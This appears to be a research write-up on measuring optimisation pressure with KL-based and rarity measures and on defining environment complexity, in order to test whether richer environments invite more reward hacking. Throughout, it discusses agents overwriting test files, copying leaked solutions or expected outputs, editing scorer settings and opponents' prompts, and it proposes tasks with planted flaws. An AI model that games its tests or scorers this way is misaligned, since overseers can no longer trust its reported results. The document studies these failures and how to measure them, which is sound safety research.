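The complexity claim compares environments at equal optimisation pressure, so testing it requires a measure of pressure that is comparable across environments. KL divergence is the obvious candidate because we can calculate it both for a model that writes one answer and for an agent that takes fifty steps, but in a long task the same number of nats can correspond to very different changes in behaviour.

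### Why KL divergence worked in the text task

Gao, Schulman and Hilton kept the optimisation method, starting policy and task the same along each curve, so an extra nat of KL divergence meant roughly the same kind of change from one run to the next. The kind of change differed between methods, even on this one task.

The policy in a single-turn task also doesn't influence which prompt it receives, so changing its behaviour doesn't change the situations it faces. In a multi-step task, a slight change in behaviour can lead the policy into quite different situations.

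### The chain rule for trajectories

Let hₜ be everything the agent has observed and done before decision t, let aₜ be the action it then takes, and let oₜ₊₁ be what it observes next. The probability that policy π produces a trajectory τ is

P(τ | π) = P(o₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

The starting policy π₀ has the same formula, with π₀ in place of π. If we divide one by the other, the environment's own probabilities appear above and below the line and cancel:

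P(τ | π) / P(τ | π₀) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging over the optimised policy's trajectories then gives

KL(trajectories) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π₀(· | hₜ) ) ].

The KL divergence of a whole trajectory is therefore the expected sum of the policy's KL divergences at each decision. An experimenter can calculate it from the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions, without a model of the environment. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states the same rule for text, where the KL divergence of a sequence is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token.

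Two runs with the same KL penalty coefficient can end up at very different KL divergences, depending on how the penalty is implemented, so the coefficient is not a substitute for measuring the divergence. Tang and Munos show that several open-source projects calculate the penalty's gradient incorrectly. In one version of the mistake, the gradient is zero on average, so the penalty adds only noise. Another version ignores each token's effect on later ones.

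The software can distort the measurement too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the program that generates text and the one that trains the model often assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. A discrepancy of 0.0001 nats per token, a value they use in an example, would add up to about 0.4 nats over 4,096 tokens. Experimenters can avoid most of this error by using the same software to calculate both policies' probabilities.

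### What the same number of nats can do

Suppose someone runs an agent 16 times on a task and keeps the trajectory with the highest proxy reward. The usual best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats. This bound is the same whether an episode has one turn or fifty, because the selection happens once, at the end. Averaged over fifty turns, it is less than 0.04 nats per turn.

If a scorer can rate individual actions, the agent can instead sample 16 candidate actions at every turn and keep the best. Over fifty turns it generates 800 actions, as many as in 16 complete trajectories, but the KL divergence can reach 92 nats. Reaching 92 nats by selecting among complete trajectories would require about 10⁴⁰ of them.

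Best-of-n also selects for luck when the environment is partly random. If one of the tests a program has to pass fails at random, the best of 16 trajectories will tend to be one where it passed. Selection then raises that test's pass rate, which no policy could do by choosing different actions, so the environment's probabilities no longer cancel. Some of the 1.84 nats therefore reflect luck rather than the quality of decisions.

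Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and small changes at each turn add up. Turning an even choice between two actions into a 72 to 28 preference takes a shift of about 0.1 nats. If this happens at each of fifty turns, the total is about 5 nats.

The same 5 nats can instead come from making a single action certain. If the starting policy would overwrite the test files in 0.67 percent of episodes, making it do so every time requires −ln(0.0067), or 5 nats. The policy could otherwise behave as before. Raising the rate only to 10 percent would take less than 0.2 nats. The agent that now cheats in every episode therefore has the same trajectory KL divergence as the one whose habits changed slightly throughout the task.

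Dividing by the number of turns doesn't solve the problem, and it hides how a longer episode can make an exploit easier to reach. Suppose the starting policy uses an exploit with probability 0.001 at every turn. In a one-turn task, making the exploit certain takes 6.9 nats. Over fifty turns, the starting policy uses it at least once in 4.9 percent of episodes, so making at least one use certain takes only 3.0 nats, or 0.06 nats per turn.

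A small total can also hide a large change in a rare situation. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on a sequence's total KL divergence also limits the largest change at a single step. In an example adapted from their argument, a situation arises in one episode in 1,000, and the optimised policy always responds with an action that previously had probability 0.0067. This change adds only 0.005 nats to the total, but it may matter more than all the other changes together if the action deletes a user's files.

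### Changes of wording that change no action

Language-model agents act by writing text, and many different texts can have the same effect. An agent might explain at length that it is going to list a directory, or simply list it. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separate the two kinds of change. Their subject is the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that connect a model to its task. They treat all outputs that the harness would execute in the same way as one action, and apply the chain rule again at each decision:

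KL(outputs) = KL(actions) + average KL(wording, given the action).

Suppose the starting policy introduces each command with one of four equally likely phrasings, and training makes it always use the same one. This adds ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, to the trajectory KL divergence at every turn. After fifty turns the total is 69 nats, although the agent runs the same commands with the same probabilities. Longer tasks leave more room for this kind of drift, so when two environments are compared at equal trajectory KL, the policy may have been under less real optimisation pressure in the one with longer tasks.

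To remove the wording term exactly, we'd have to add up the probabilities of every text that leads to the same action, which is impossible for open-ended output. Mu and colleagues instead sampled outputs repeatedly at the same point in a coding task and sorted them into categories such as inspecting files, modifying files, running commands and planning. They used this to compare a small model with a stronger one, but it would also work for an optimised policy and its starting policy. Their categories would be too coarse to detect exploits, because repairing a program and overwriting its tests would both count as modifying files.

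The wording of an action can itself affect the agent's score and later behaviour. A confident final summary may influence a language-model judge, and an agent's notes to itself stay in its context and affect later decisions. The split cleanly separates pressure from noise only when wording has neither effect.

### Low KL divergence late in an episode

The chain rule also gives a figure for each turn, but Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TurnOPD*, give reasons to doubt that such figures show where in an episode optimisation has changed the agent most. They trained small "student" agents to imitate stronger "teachers" and recorded the KL divergence between student and teacher at each turn. The deepest third of turns contributed only 3.6 to 4.5 percent of the total in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 11 to 13 percent in a question-answering task that required several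 searches.

When Zhou and colleagues separated successful ALFWorld episodes from failed ones, the failed episodes usually had lower KL divergence, particularly in late turns. If KL divergence measured how much correction the student needed, it should have been higher in failed episodes. Low divergence in late turns therefore does not necessarily mean that the student has learned to match the teacher. They attribute the pattern to failing agents often getting stuck in a loop, such as repeating an invalid command, which makes the next words easy for both models to predict.

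They formalise this by assuming that the context forces part of the next-token distribution to be the same for student and teacher. If the forced part has weight λ, the measured KL divergence is at most 1 − λ times the divergence between the remaining parts. With λ = 0.9, a divergence of 1 nat between those parts would add at most 0.1 nats to the measured value. In the search task, failed episodes did have higher KL divergence than successful ones, as one would first expect, though the difference faded in later turns. The loop explanation may therefore apply mainly to tasks in which agents fail by repeating themselves.

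These studies compare a policy with a teacher, whereas measuring optimisation pressure means comparing a policy with its own starting point. The same thing could plausibly happen there, since an agent stuck in a loop would probably continue it under either policy. An early exploit can produce a similar pattern without a loop. If the agent overwrites the tests at turn 3 and then acts as its starting policy would have with the altered files, every later turn adds zero to the total KL divergence. The total is still correct, but all the consequences of the exploit occur in turns with low KL divergence.

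### Measuring where behaviour leads

A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state. Comparing two policies' occupancy measures shows whether optimisation has changed where the agent ends up, which comparing individual decisions can obscure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested whether the choice between these comparisons makes a practical difference to reward hacking.

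One example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chooses insulin doses, the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy mainly rewards lower insulin costs. At each decision, one optimised policy was only somewhat more likely than the starting policy to give slightly less insulin, but the patient's glucose typically ended up far outside the healthy range.

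A simplified version of the example shows why. It has 100 independent doses, each drawn from a normal distribution. One policy lowers the average of every dose by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each change adds 0.005 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 0.5 nats, and the expected total amount of insulin falls by one standard deviation of that total. Another policy alternately raises and lowers the average dose by the same amount. Its trajectory KL divergence is also 0.5 nats, but the expected total amount of insulin doesn't change.

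Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments and penalised them for moving away from a starting policy, which they call the base policy. In a traffic simulator, a few automated cars had to reduce everyone's commuting time, but the proxy was average speed. Without the penalty, a car learned to block the slip road so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot that watered tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered. Another environment was a single-turn text task, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

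They compared penalties on action distributions with penalties on occupancy measures, and KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises rare behaviour more heavily. For each kind of penalty, the table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and the occupancy columns count visits to state-action pairs.

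| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Text | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action KL | Same as action chi-squared |

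The largest practical difference was in the glucose task. Penalties on actions prevented the disaster but left the patient no better off than under the base policy. The chi-squared occupancy penalty achieved 86 percent of the improvement gained by training directly on the true reward, which scored −43.4. The gain in traffic was small by comparison. Counting only states, not actions, gave mixed results. It worked better than counting both in the pandemic task (−10.24 with KL divergence), but with chi-squared divergence in traffic it scored −2.18, worse than either action penalty.

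In the text task the two approaches are identical, because the policy's answer doesn't affect which prompt it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers optimise language models over many turns or with tools.

### Chi-squared divergence and rare behaviour

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each event's probability under the optimised policy and its probability under the original policy. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it grows much faster when the optimised policy makes a rare event more likely. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed error, raising the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1 percent produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

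Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward in the states and actions that the base policy visits. If we express both gains in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, true reward must rise by at least 0.75. If the policy needed a divergence of 9 to achieve the same proxy gain, the guaranteed improvement would be zero, though true reward could still rise.

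They also prove that almost no penalty based on average action divergence can give such a guarantee in every environment. Their proof uses an agent that can leave a good state permanently. If the chance of leaving rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent per step, the KL divergence at each decision is below 0.0004 nats, but the chance of leaving within 500 steps rises from 39 to 63 percent.

This result is a reason to sum KL divergence over the episode instead of averaging it. The sum in this example is 0.12 nats, which is small but much easier to notice than the average. Reducing a trajectory to visit frequencies can only discard information, so the trajectory KL divergence is an upper limit on the KL divergence between occupancy measures. That limit may be too loose to be useful, because the divergence between occupancy measures can be far smaller, as with the alternating insulin doses.

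The experimental evidence for chi-squared divergence is less consistent than the evidence for occupancy measures. Chi-squared divergence beat KL divergence in all four multi-step environments when applied to state-action occupancy, but in only one of the four when applied to actions. In the text task, chi-squared divergence was more reliable than KL. Policies trained with it beat the base policy in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons in every run, whereas in one of the five runs with a KL penalty, the policy learned to exploit the reward model and won only 12 percent.

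For all these results, the researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at true reward, an advantage developers usually don't have. The experiments also tested occupancy divergence as a way to restrain a policy, not as an axis for comparing environments. A penalty that prevents more harm probably tracks the harmful changes better, but readers can't infer from the table how much overoptimisation to expect at a given occupancy divergence.

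For an agent in a shell, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a state. If the state includes the full history of the episode, only one sequence of actions and observations leads to each state. The KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the sum of the KL divergences at each decision (with the same weighting of later steps), so measuring occupancy adds no information. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for text written one token at a time. An experimenter would have to summarise the state, for example by recording which files the agent has changed and whether the tests are intact. The result would depend on the choice of summary, and would miss any exploit that the summary doesn't record.

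Estimating the divergence also requires training a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' visits apart. In the glucose task, the discriminator's estimates closely matched the exact values. Training broke down completely unless the researchers limited how much the discriminator could change the reward.

### Measures based on scores and effort

Proxy-reward gain is the easiest alternative to measure, but it does not reliably indicate how pressure compares across environments. A rise from 20 to 60 percent of tests passed might take months of training in one environment and a single lucky edit in another. An easy exploit raises proxy reward under very little pressure, so matching environments by proxy gain would cancel part of the effect the experiment is supposed to measure. Researchers can still use the comparison to answer the narrower question of how much of an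 equal proxy gain reflects true improvement.

The number of trajectories sampled is a useful measure of search because it determines how likely the agent is to come across a rare exploit. It doesn't measure how strongly the training algorithm responds to what the agent finds. With a low learning rate, a policy can be almost unchanged after 100,000 episodes. Training compute has the same limitation, and it also rises with episode length and model size. If a fifty-turn episode takes fifty times as much compute as a one-turn episode, matching compute gives the agent in the longer task one-fiftieth as many attempts. That comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't hold optimisation pressure constant.

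A better option is to measure how rarely the starting policy scores as high as the optimised one. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation power by the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, with a smaller share meaning more power. This can be adapted to agents as −ln p, where p is the share of the starting policy's episodes whose proxy score is at least the optimised policy's median. If one starting episode in 1,000 scores that high, the rarity is 6.9 nats.

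Rarity depends only on the order of scores, so it doesn't matter if one environment awards points and another counts tests. For best-of-16, rarity is about 3.2 nats in any environment where scores don't tie, compared with 0.7 nats for the unoptimised policy. Changes in wording that don't affect the score don't affect rarity either.

If a policy always reaches a score that the starting policy reaches with probability p, its trajectory KL divergence from the starting policy must be at least −ln p. The minimum is lower for a policy that reaches the score only half the time, at about 2.8 nats if the starting policy reaches it with probability 1 in 1,000.

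Rarity is a poor measure when many episodes have the same score. If the starting policy already passes every test in 30 percent of episodes, the rarity can't exceed 1.2 nats, however long training continues. Very rare scores are also hard to measure. If none of 10,000 starting episodes reaches the optimised policy's score, we can conclude only that the rarity is above 8.1 nats, with about 95 percent confidence.

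Like all the KL measures, this measure depends on the starting policy, and using the same model in both environments doesn't make the starting policies equivalent. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in a trained web agent's observations, which didn't change the best decision in any situation. The agent's success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 percent. The interface also affects how many decisions an agent makes. One model made nearly three times as many calls under the DeepAgents coding harness as under the Terminus-2 harness. Its estimated loss from departing from a stronger model's choices was similar per decision under both harnesses, but about three times as large in total under DeepAgents.

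| Measure | What it needs | What it leaves out | Comparison across environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory KL | Both policies' probabilities for every token | Whether a change affects actions, outcomes or scores | Same units, but longer tasks allow more irrelevant change |
| Action-level KL | Repeated samples at the same point, sorted into actions | Consequences of actions, and wording that affects the scorer | Fair only if the categories are equally detailed |
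| Occupancy divergence | Visits by both policies, a summary of the state and usually a discriminator | Anything absent from the summary | Fair only if the summaries are equivalent |
| Proxy-reward gain | Scores before and after optimisation | How hard the gain was to achieve | Poor, because scales and easy exploits differ |
| Trajectories sampled | A count | How strongly training responds to each score | Fair for search effort, though episodes differ in length |
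| Training compute | A record of computation | How much of it went on running long episodes | Fair for cost, but not for pressure |
| Rarity of the score | Many scored episodes from the starting policy | Changes that don't affect the score, and differences among very rare scores | Good if ties are uncommon and starting policies are similar |

### Reporting more than one measure

An experiment on the complexity claim should report at least two of these measures. Trajectory KL and rarity are a good pair because KL includes every change in the policy's output, while rarity includes only changes that affect its score. The numbers below are invented, with true reward on a common scale.

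| Environment | Trajectory KL | Rarity | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 nats | 4.5 nats | +0.8 |
| Richer, early in training | 5 nats | 2.0 nats | +0.9 |
| Richer, later in training | 20 nats | 4.5 nats | +0.2 |

The richer environment looks slightly safer at 5 nats of trajectory KL but much worse at a rarity of 4.5 nats. The experimenter can't count this for or against the complexity claim until they explain why the two measures differ. Action-level KL would help explain the disagreement. If 15 of the 20 nats came from changes of wording, the comparison at equal trajectory KL was unfair to the simple environment, where the policy had been selected much more strongly for its score. If the richer environment had done worse on both measures, the conclusion would not have depended on which one the experimenter chose.

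If trajectory KL keeps rising within a single run but rarity doesn't, the policy may be drifting in ways that don't affect its score, or the score may have reached its maximum. If rarity jumps while trajectory KL rises only a little, the policy has probably found a few actions that strongly affect the score. These actions may be a legitimate solution or an exploit, so the trajectories from just before and after the jump are worth auditing first.

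## Defining environment complexity and varying one part at a time

An experimenter who can match optimisation pressure still has to decide what makes one environment more complex than another. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) separates the complexity of an environment from the complexity of a task within it. A real street contains thousands of objects, but moving forward one yard is trivial for a self-driving car that has a command for it. Chess has only a few kinds of object, yet beating a strong opponent is hard. Adding an object can also make a task easier. A boulder makes a maze more complex, but if it blocks a wrong turning, the agent has fewer paths to search.

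### Eight quantities and how to measure them

For the complexity claim, we can split environment complexity into eight quantities. The last column lists what else often changes when someone increases each one.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What often changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | The step limit, and the steps an honest solution needs | Honest difficulty, chances to find an exploit |
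| Number and power of actions | The number of tools, and what each can change | Size of the state, exploit surface |
| Size of the state | The number of files, objects or settings that can differ | Steps needed, share observed |
| Share of the state observed | The fraction of relevant facts in the agent's observations | Honest difficulty, visibility of exploits |
| Other agents | Their number, and whether they adapt | Randomness, new targets for exploitation |
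| Difficulty of the honest solution | The success rate and step count of a solver that can't use exploits | Episode length, appeal of exploits |
| Size and visibility of the exploit surface | The number of known exploits, and how often the starting policy encounters each | Highest available score, accuracy of the scorer |
| Scorer coverage | The share of deliberately inserted faults that lower the score | Difficulty of earning reward, exploit surface |

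Episode length combines the time allowed with the work required. Longer episodes also make multi-step reward hacking possible. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method, defines this as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone. For example, an agent might unlock a test file and then overwrite it, which it couldn't do in a one-step episode.

The power of actions is harder to measure than their number. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) uses language models to score tools from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and separates tools that read information from those that write or process it. But difficulty is a poor guide to power, since a delete command that needs only a file name can destroy a test suite, while a statistics tool with twenty settings may change nothing. For the complexity claim, a list of what each tool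 can alter is more useful, especially if it shows whether the tool can alter anything the scorer reads.

An exploit's visibility depends on the prompt as well as the environment. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted the same two leaks, a reference solution and the task's tests, in 89 terminal tasks. Their prompts ranged from no warning to an order not to read the folder containing the leaks. The most explicit prompt names the folder, so it makes the leaks easier to find while forbidding their use. To vary visibility alone, an experimenter could move the folder and leave the prompt unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that every study report whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code.

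Scorer coverage is different from the number of scores a scorer produces. True reward can be a single number, and an agent that optimised it would neglect nothing that mattered. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* nevertheless argues that a single overall score controls only one dimension of quality, however large the reward model behind it. Inserting faults into finished work measures coverage more directly than counting scores. If a scorer lowers its mark for 12 of 20 inserted faults, it covers 60 percent of them, though this figure leaves out any kind of fault that the experimenter didn't think to insert.

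### How one change brings others with it

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested language-model agents in a game where the agent collects keys and leaves through a door. They enlarged the grid from 6×6 to 10×10 cells but always showed the agent a 5×5 window. The window covers up to 69 percent of the smallest grid but only 25 percent of the largest, so the larger environment was also less observable. Episodes also grew longer, with GPT-5.2's successful ones averaging 35 steps on the smallest grid and 85 on the largest. Conditions in the game shifted every 25 steps, so longer episodes contained more shifts. In separate tests, they switched off every disturbance except the one under study. This isolates its effect much better, but they ran only five games per setting.

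"Difficulty" can also mean different things within one study. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text games and varied the difficulty of three of them. They added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves and triples the number of states. They shuffled the 15-puzzle more times, which tends to lengthen the solution but leaves the number of states unchanged. They allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, which shortens the episode. Longer episodes alone therefore can't explain an effect that appears in all three games.

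The one-player and two-player games are harder to compare because the available exploits also differ. In the one-player games, an agent can read a hidden solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In the two-player games, it can instead read or edit its opponent's prompt. A difference in exploit rates could therefore come from the presence of another agent or from the different exploits.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built standard and hard versions of tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. The hard versions have two to ten times as much data, more decoys, tighter time and memory limits, adversarial inputs, stricter formats and more hidden checks. They required more work, with successful honest runs taking a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The extra hidden checks also change scorer coverage, although Thaman describes the exploit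 surface as unchanged. Adding decoys may have given agents more to exploit, because the paper lists decoys among the information that its file-access restrictions are meant to keep from agents.

The same benchmark links tasks into chains. In each family, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Going from four steps to five therefore changes both the chain's length and what the agent can verify. Thaman suggests that the hidden data is why exploit rates jump at the fifth step.

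A task can become harder while remaining solvable. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) generates text-based worlds with adjustable rooms and objects, locks 40 percent of the doors or containers, and ensures the agent can still complete the task. It then adds distracting objects to make the reasoning harder.

### Why a single number is not enough

Doctor and colleagues propose combining the components of complexity into one value. This requires choosing weights, for example how many extra tools count as much as doubling the episode length, and changing these weights can change which environment ranks as more complex.

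Simpler measures of complexity avoid the weights but can still rank environments in a different order than exploitability does. Consider two invented program-repair tasks. The Archive contains 100 log files of random data, each of which the agent can mark as read or unread. A skilled programmer needs two hours for the repair, and the tests run on a machine the agent can't reach. The Desk contains three files and needs ten minutes, but the agent can overwrite the file that holds the expected outputs.

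- **Description length** is the length of the shortest program that would generate the environment. The random data gives the Archive a much longer description. Making the Desk's answer file read-only would remove the exploit but might change the description by a single bit. Nobody can calculate the shortest program in general, so in practice researchers would have to estimate it, for instance by compressing the environment's code and data.
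- **The number of reachable states** is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, in the Archive, because of the read and unread marks alone. None of these marks affects the score.
- **Human completion time** is twelve times as long in the Archive. It measures honest work, and a person doing that work might never notice the answer file.

All three measures rank the Archive as more complex, although only the Desk has a known exploit. If we moved the writable answer file from the Desk to the Archive, the rankings would stay the same, but the more complex environment would then be the one with the known exploit.

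Researchers have also proposed measures of how hard it is to learn or earn reward. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) measures roughly how many steps ahead an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can use random play as a good enough guide to what follows. In 155 environments without randomness, bounds based on this number correlated closely with the performance of PPO, the algorithm Gao, Schulman and Hilton used. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) instead measures how much reward policies of different complexity can earn in an environment. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) proposes an information-theoretic measure that researchers can estimate even for large environments and neural-network policies.

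These measures depend on which reward the experimenter uses. On the Desk, an agent that overwrites the answer file with its first action can earn full proxy reward, so the effective horizon for proxy reward may be very short, making the environment appear simpler. An experimenter could calculate the measure with both proxy reward and an estimate of true reward. A much lower result for proxy reward would suggest an easy exploit.

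Measures based on how long models take to solve a task have a similar weakness. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni classified their terminal tasks by models' average solving time. If those averages include runs in which the agent copied a leaked solution, tasks where this happened often will look easier than they are.

### The circularity problem

To test whether more complex environments contain more exploits, we need to define complexity by other quantities, such as the number of tools or files, and measure exploits separately. If we defined complexity by the number of exploits, the claim would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

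The claim then divides into two questions. Does adding tools or files create more exploits? If the exploits stay the same, does a richer environment make an agent more likely to use them? *Hack-Verifiable Environments* provides a way to study the second question because it defines the planted exploits separately from the underlying environment, so experimenters can keep those exploits fixed while they change everything else.

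Keeping the exploits fixed leaves out the first question, which is central to the complexity claim. Suppose agents exploit a simple environment in 10 percent of episodes and a richer one in 30 percent. When the experimenter removes the extra exploits from the richer environment, its rate falls to 12 percent. A researcher who kept the exploits fixed from the start would find a difference of only two percentage points and might conclude that complexity hardly matters, even though the richer environment created the exploits that accounted for the other 18 points.

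Environments can also contain exploits that nobody planted. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* records only attempts to use its planted leaks, so Roth, Bercovich and Efroni describe their rates as lower bounds on true reward hacking. A study of the first question would have to search for unplanned exploits, for example by auditing high-scoring trajectories.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

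*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of reward hacking in simulators. It used traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, as Laidlaw and colleagues later did, and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues designed nine misspecified proxy rewards across the four environments, trained policies on each proxy, and measured the true reward as well. They mainly varied the size of the policy network, increasing it by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the environment.

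| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Does true reward fall? | Is there a sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
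| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk, not cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, as the policy switched to a different strategy. With average speed as the traffic proxy, for example, only the larger networks blocked the slip road. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions before visible signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but was politically damaging.

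The glucose result is more debatable. Pan and colleagues used the cost of treatment as the true reward, to represent a patient with little money, and health risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues later did the reverse. Larger networks reduced the health risk but used so much insulin that total costs rose, even after subtracting the savings from the emergency visits they prevented. Many people would consider that policy better.

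Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even in the behaviour of trained policies, so a proxy doesn't have to be obviously bad to cause a fall in true reward.

The Riverraid rows show how much the count depends on what the researchers varied. With the smooth-movement proxy, larger networks did no harm, but longer training made true reward rise and then fall. With the shooting penalty, larger networks generally flew better and scored more points. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game continued, so they survived without having to shoot. This environment exploitation doesn't appear in a table of trends across network sizes.

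Comparing the four environments doesn't show whether complexity matters, because each had its own proxies and true rewards, and the researchers used three training algorithms across them. Riverraid has by far the largest observations, since the agent sees raw pixels, yet larger networks did not lower true reward there.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their action distributions with those of a trusted policy. One detector ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time in one traffic task, but only 45 percent of the time in the pandemic task. Random guessing would get 50 percent.

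### Is a better sensor part of the agent?

Two of their other experiments are more directly relevant to the complexity claim. In the traffic simulator, they rounded each acceleration chosen by the policy to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. As they reduced this amount, giving the policy finer control of the car, proxy reward stayed roughly constant but true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the policy better information about infections. Proxy reward again changed little, and true reward fell slightly.

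Pan and colleagues count both changes as increases in the agent's capability. They define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on its actions and observations as well as its network size and training time. Doctor and colleagues also treat the precision of sensors and actuators as part of the agent. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead counts everything external to the agent as environment, including the actions it can execute.

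Experiments on the complexity claim could count a change as part of the environment if the experimenter can make it without editing the policy network or the training algorithm. The rounding happens after the network produces its output, and the testing happens in the simulated population, so both are changes to the environment, unlike changes to network size or training time.

This boundary is a convention. A company that fits a better camera to a robot can reasonably say that the robot has become more capable. But if every extra action or observation counted as optimisation power, enriching the environment would increase the pressure by definition, and nobody could compare richer and simpler environments at equal pressure.

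Under this rule, both results weakly support the complexity claim. Each comes from a single simulator and proxy, and Pan and colleagues did not measure how far the policies had moved from a common starting point. They also list the testing rate among the parameters of the infection dynamics, so increasing it may have changed more than the policy's observations.

### What later work has made of the transitions

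Pan and colleagues found that true reward dropped sharply at a capability threshold for four of their nine proxies. Later papers sometimes describe these transitions more broadly than the results allow. For example, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports that more capable agents exploit misspecified rewards more effectively, and that true reward drops sharply at a capability threshold.

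*SpecBench* (2026) found a different trend in coding agents. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. The models were not different sizes of one network, so differences in their training may explain the trend. Still, the result shows that more capable models do not always hack rewards more.

A transition can also depend on how much reward is available for honest work. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied training runs in which small language models solved problems legitimately for a time and then returned to hacking. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, two models returned to hacking sooner, although neither had become larger. A richer environment that makes honest solutions rarer could therefore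 cause an earlier transition even if it contains no additional exploits.

### A family of file-repair tasks

To separate these effects, an experimenter needs tasks in which each quantity has its own setting. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model. Its agents fill gaps in a schedule, such as a course timetable. One setting controls the number of gaps, and another controls the number of decoys, which are options that satisfy the rules for one gap but break a rule for the whole schedule. Each gap always has 25 options, so each added decoy replaces an obviously wrong option.

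We can apply the same idea to an agent that repairs a program. The project always contains 50 files. We add decoys, files that look as if they might contain the fault, by replacing obviously irrelevant files. Each fault has five visible tests, which provide the proxy reward, and five hidden tests with new inputs, which estimate the true reward. All tests run on a separate machine.

With the basic tools, the agent can list, read and edit files and run the visible tests. One planted flaw is a file containing the expected outputs of the visible tests, which the agent could copy into the program. A second is an editable settings file that sets which visible tests the scorer skips.

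| Version | Faults to repair | Step limit | Tools | Decoys | Planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 4 basic | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 120 | 4 basic | 0 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 120 | 4 basic | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 40 | 4 basic, 4 read-only | 0 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 40 | 4 basic, 4 that write | 0 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 40 | 4 basic | 20 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 40 | 4 basic | 0 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 40 | 4 basic | 0 | 2 |

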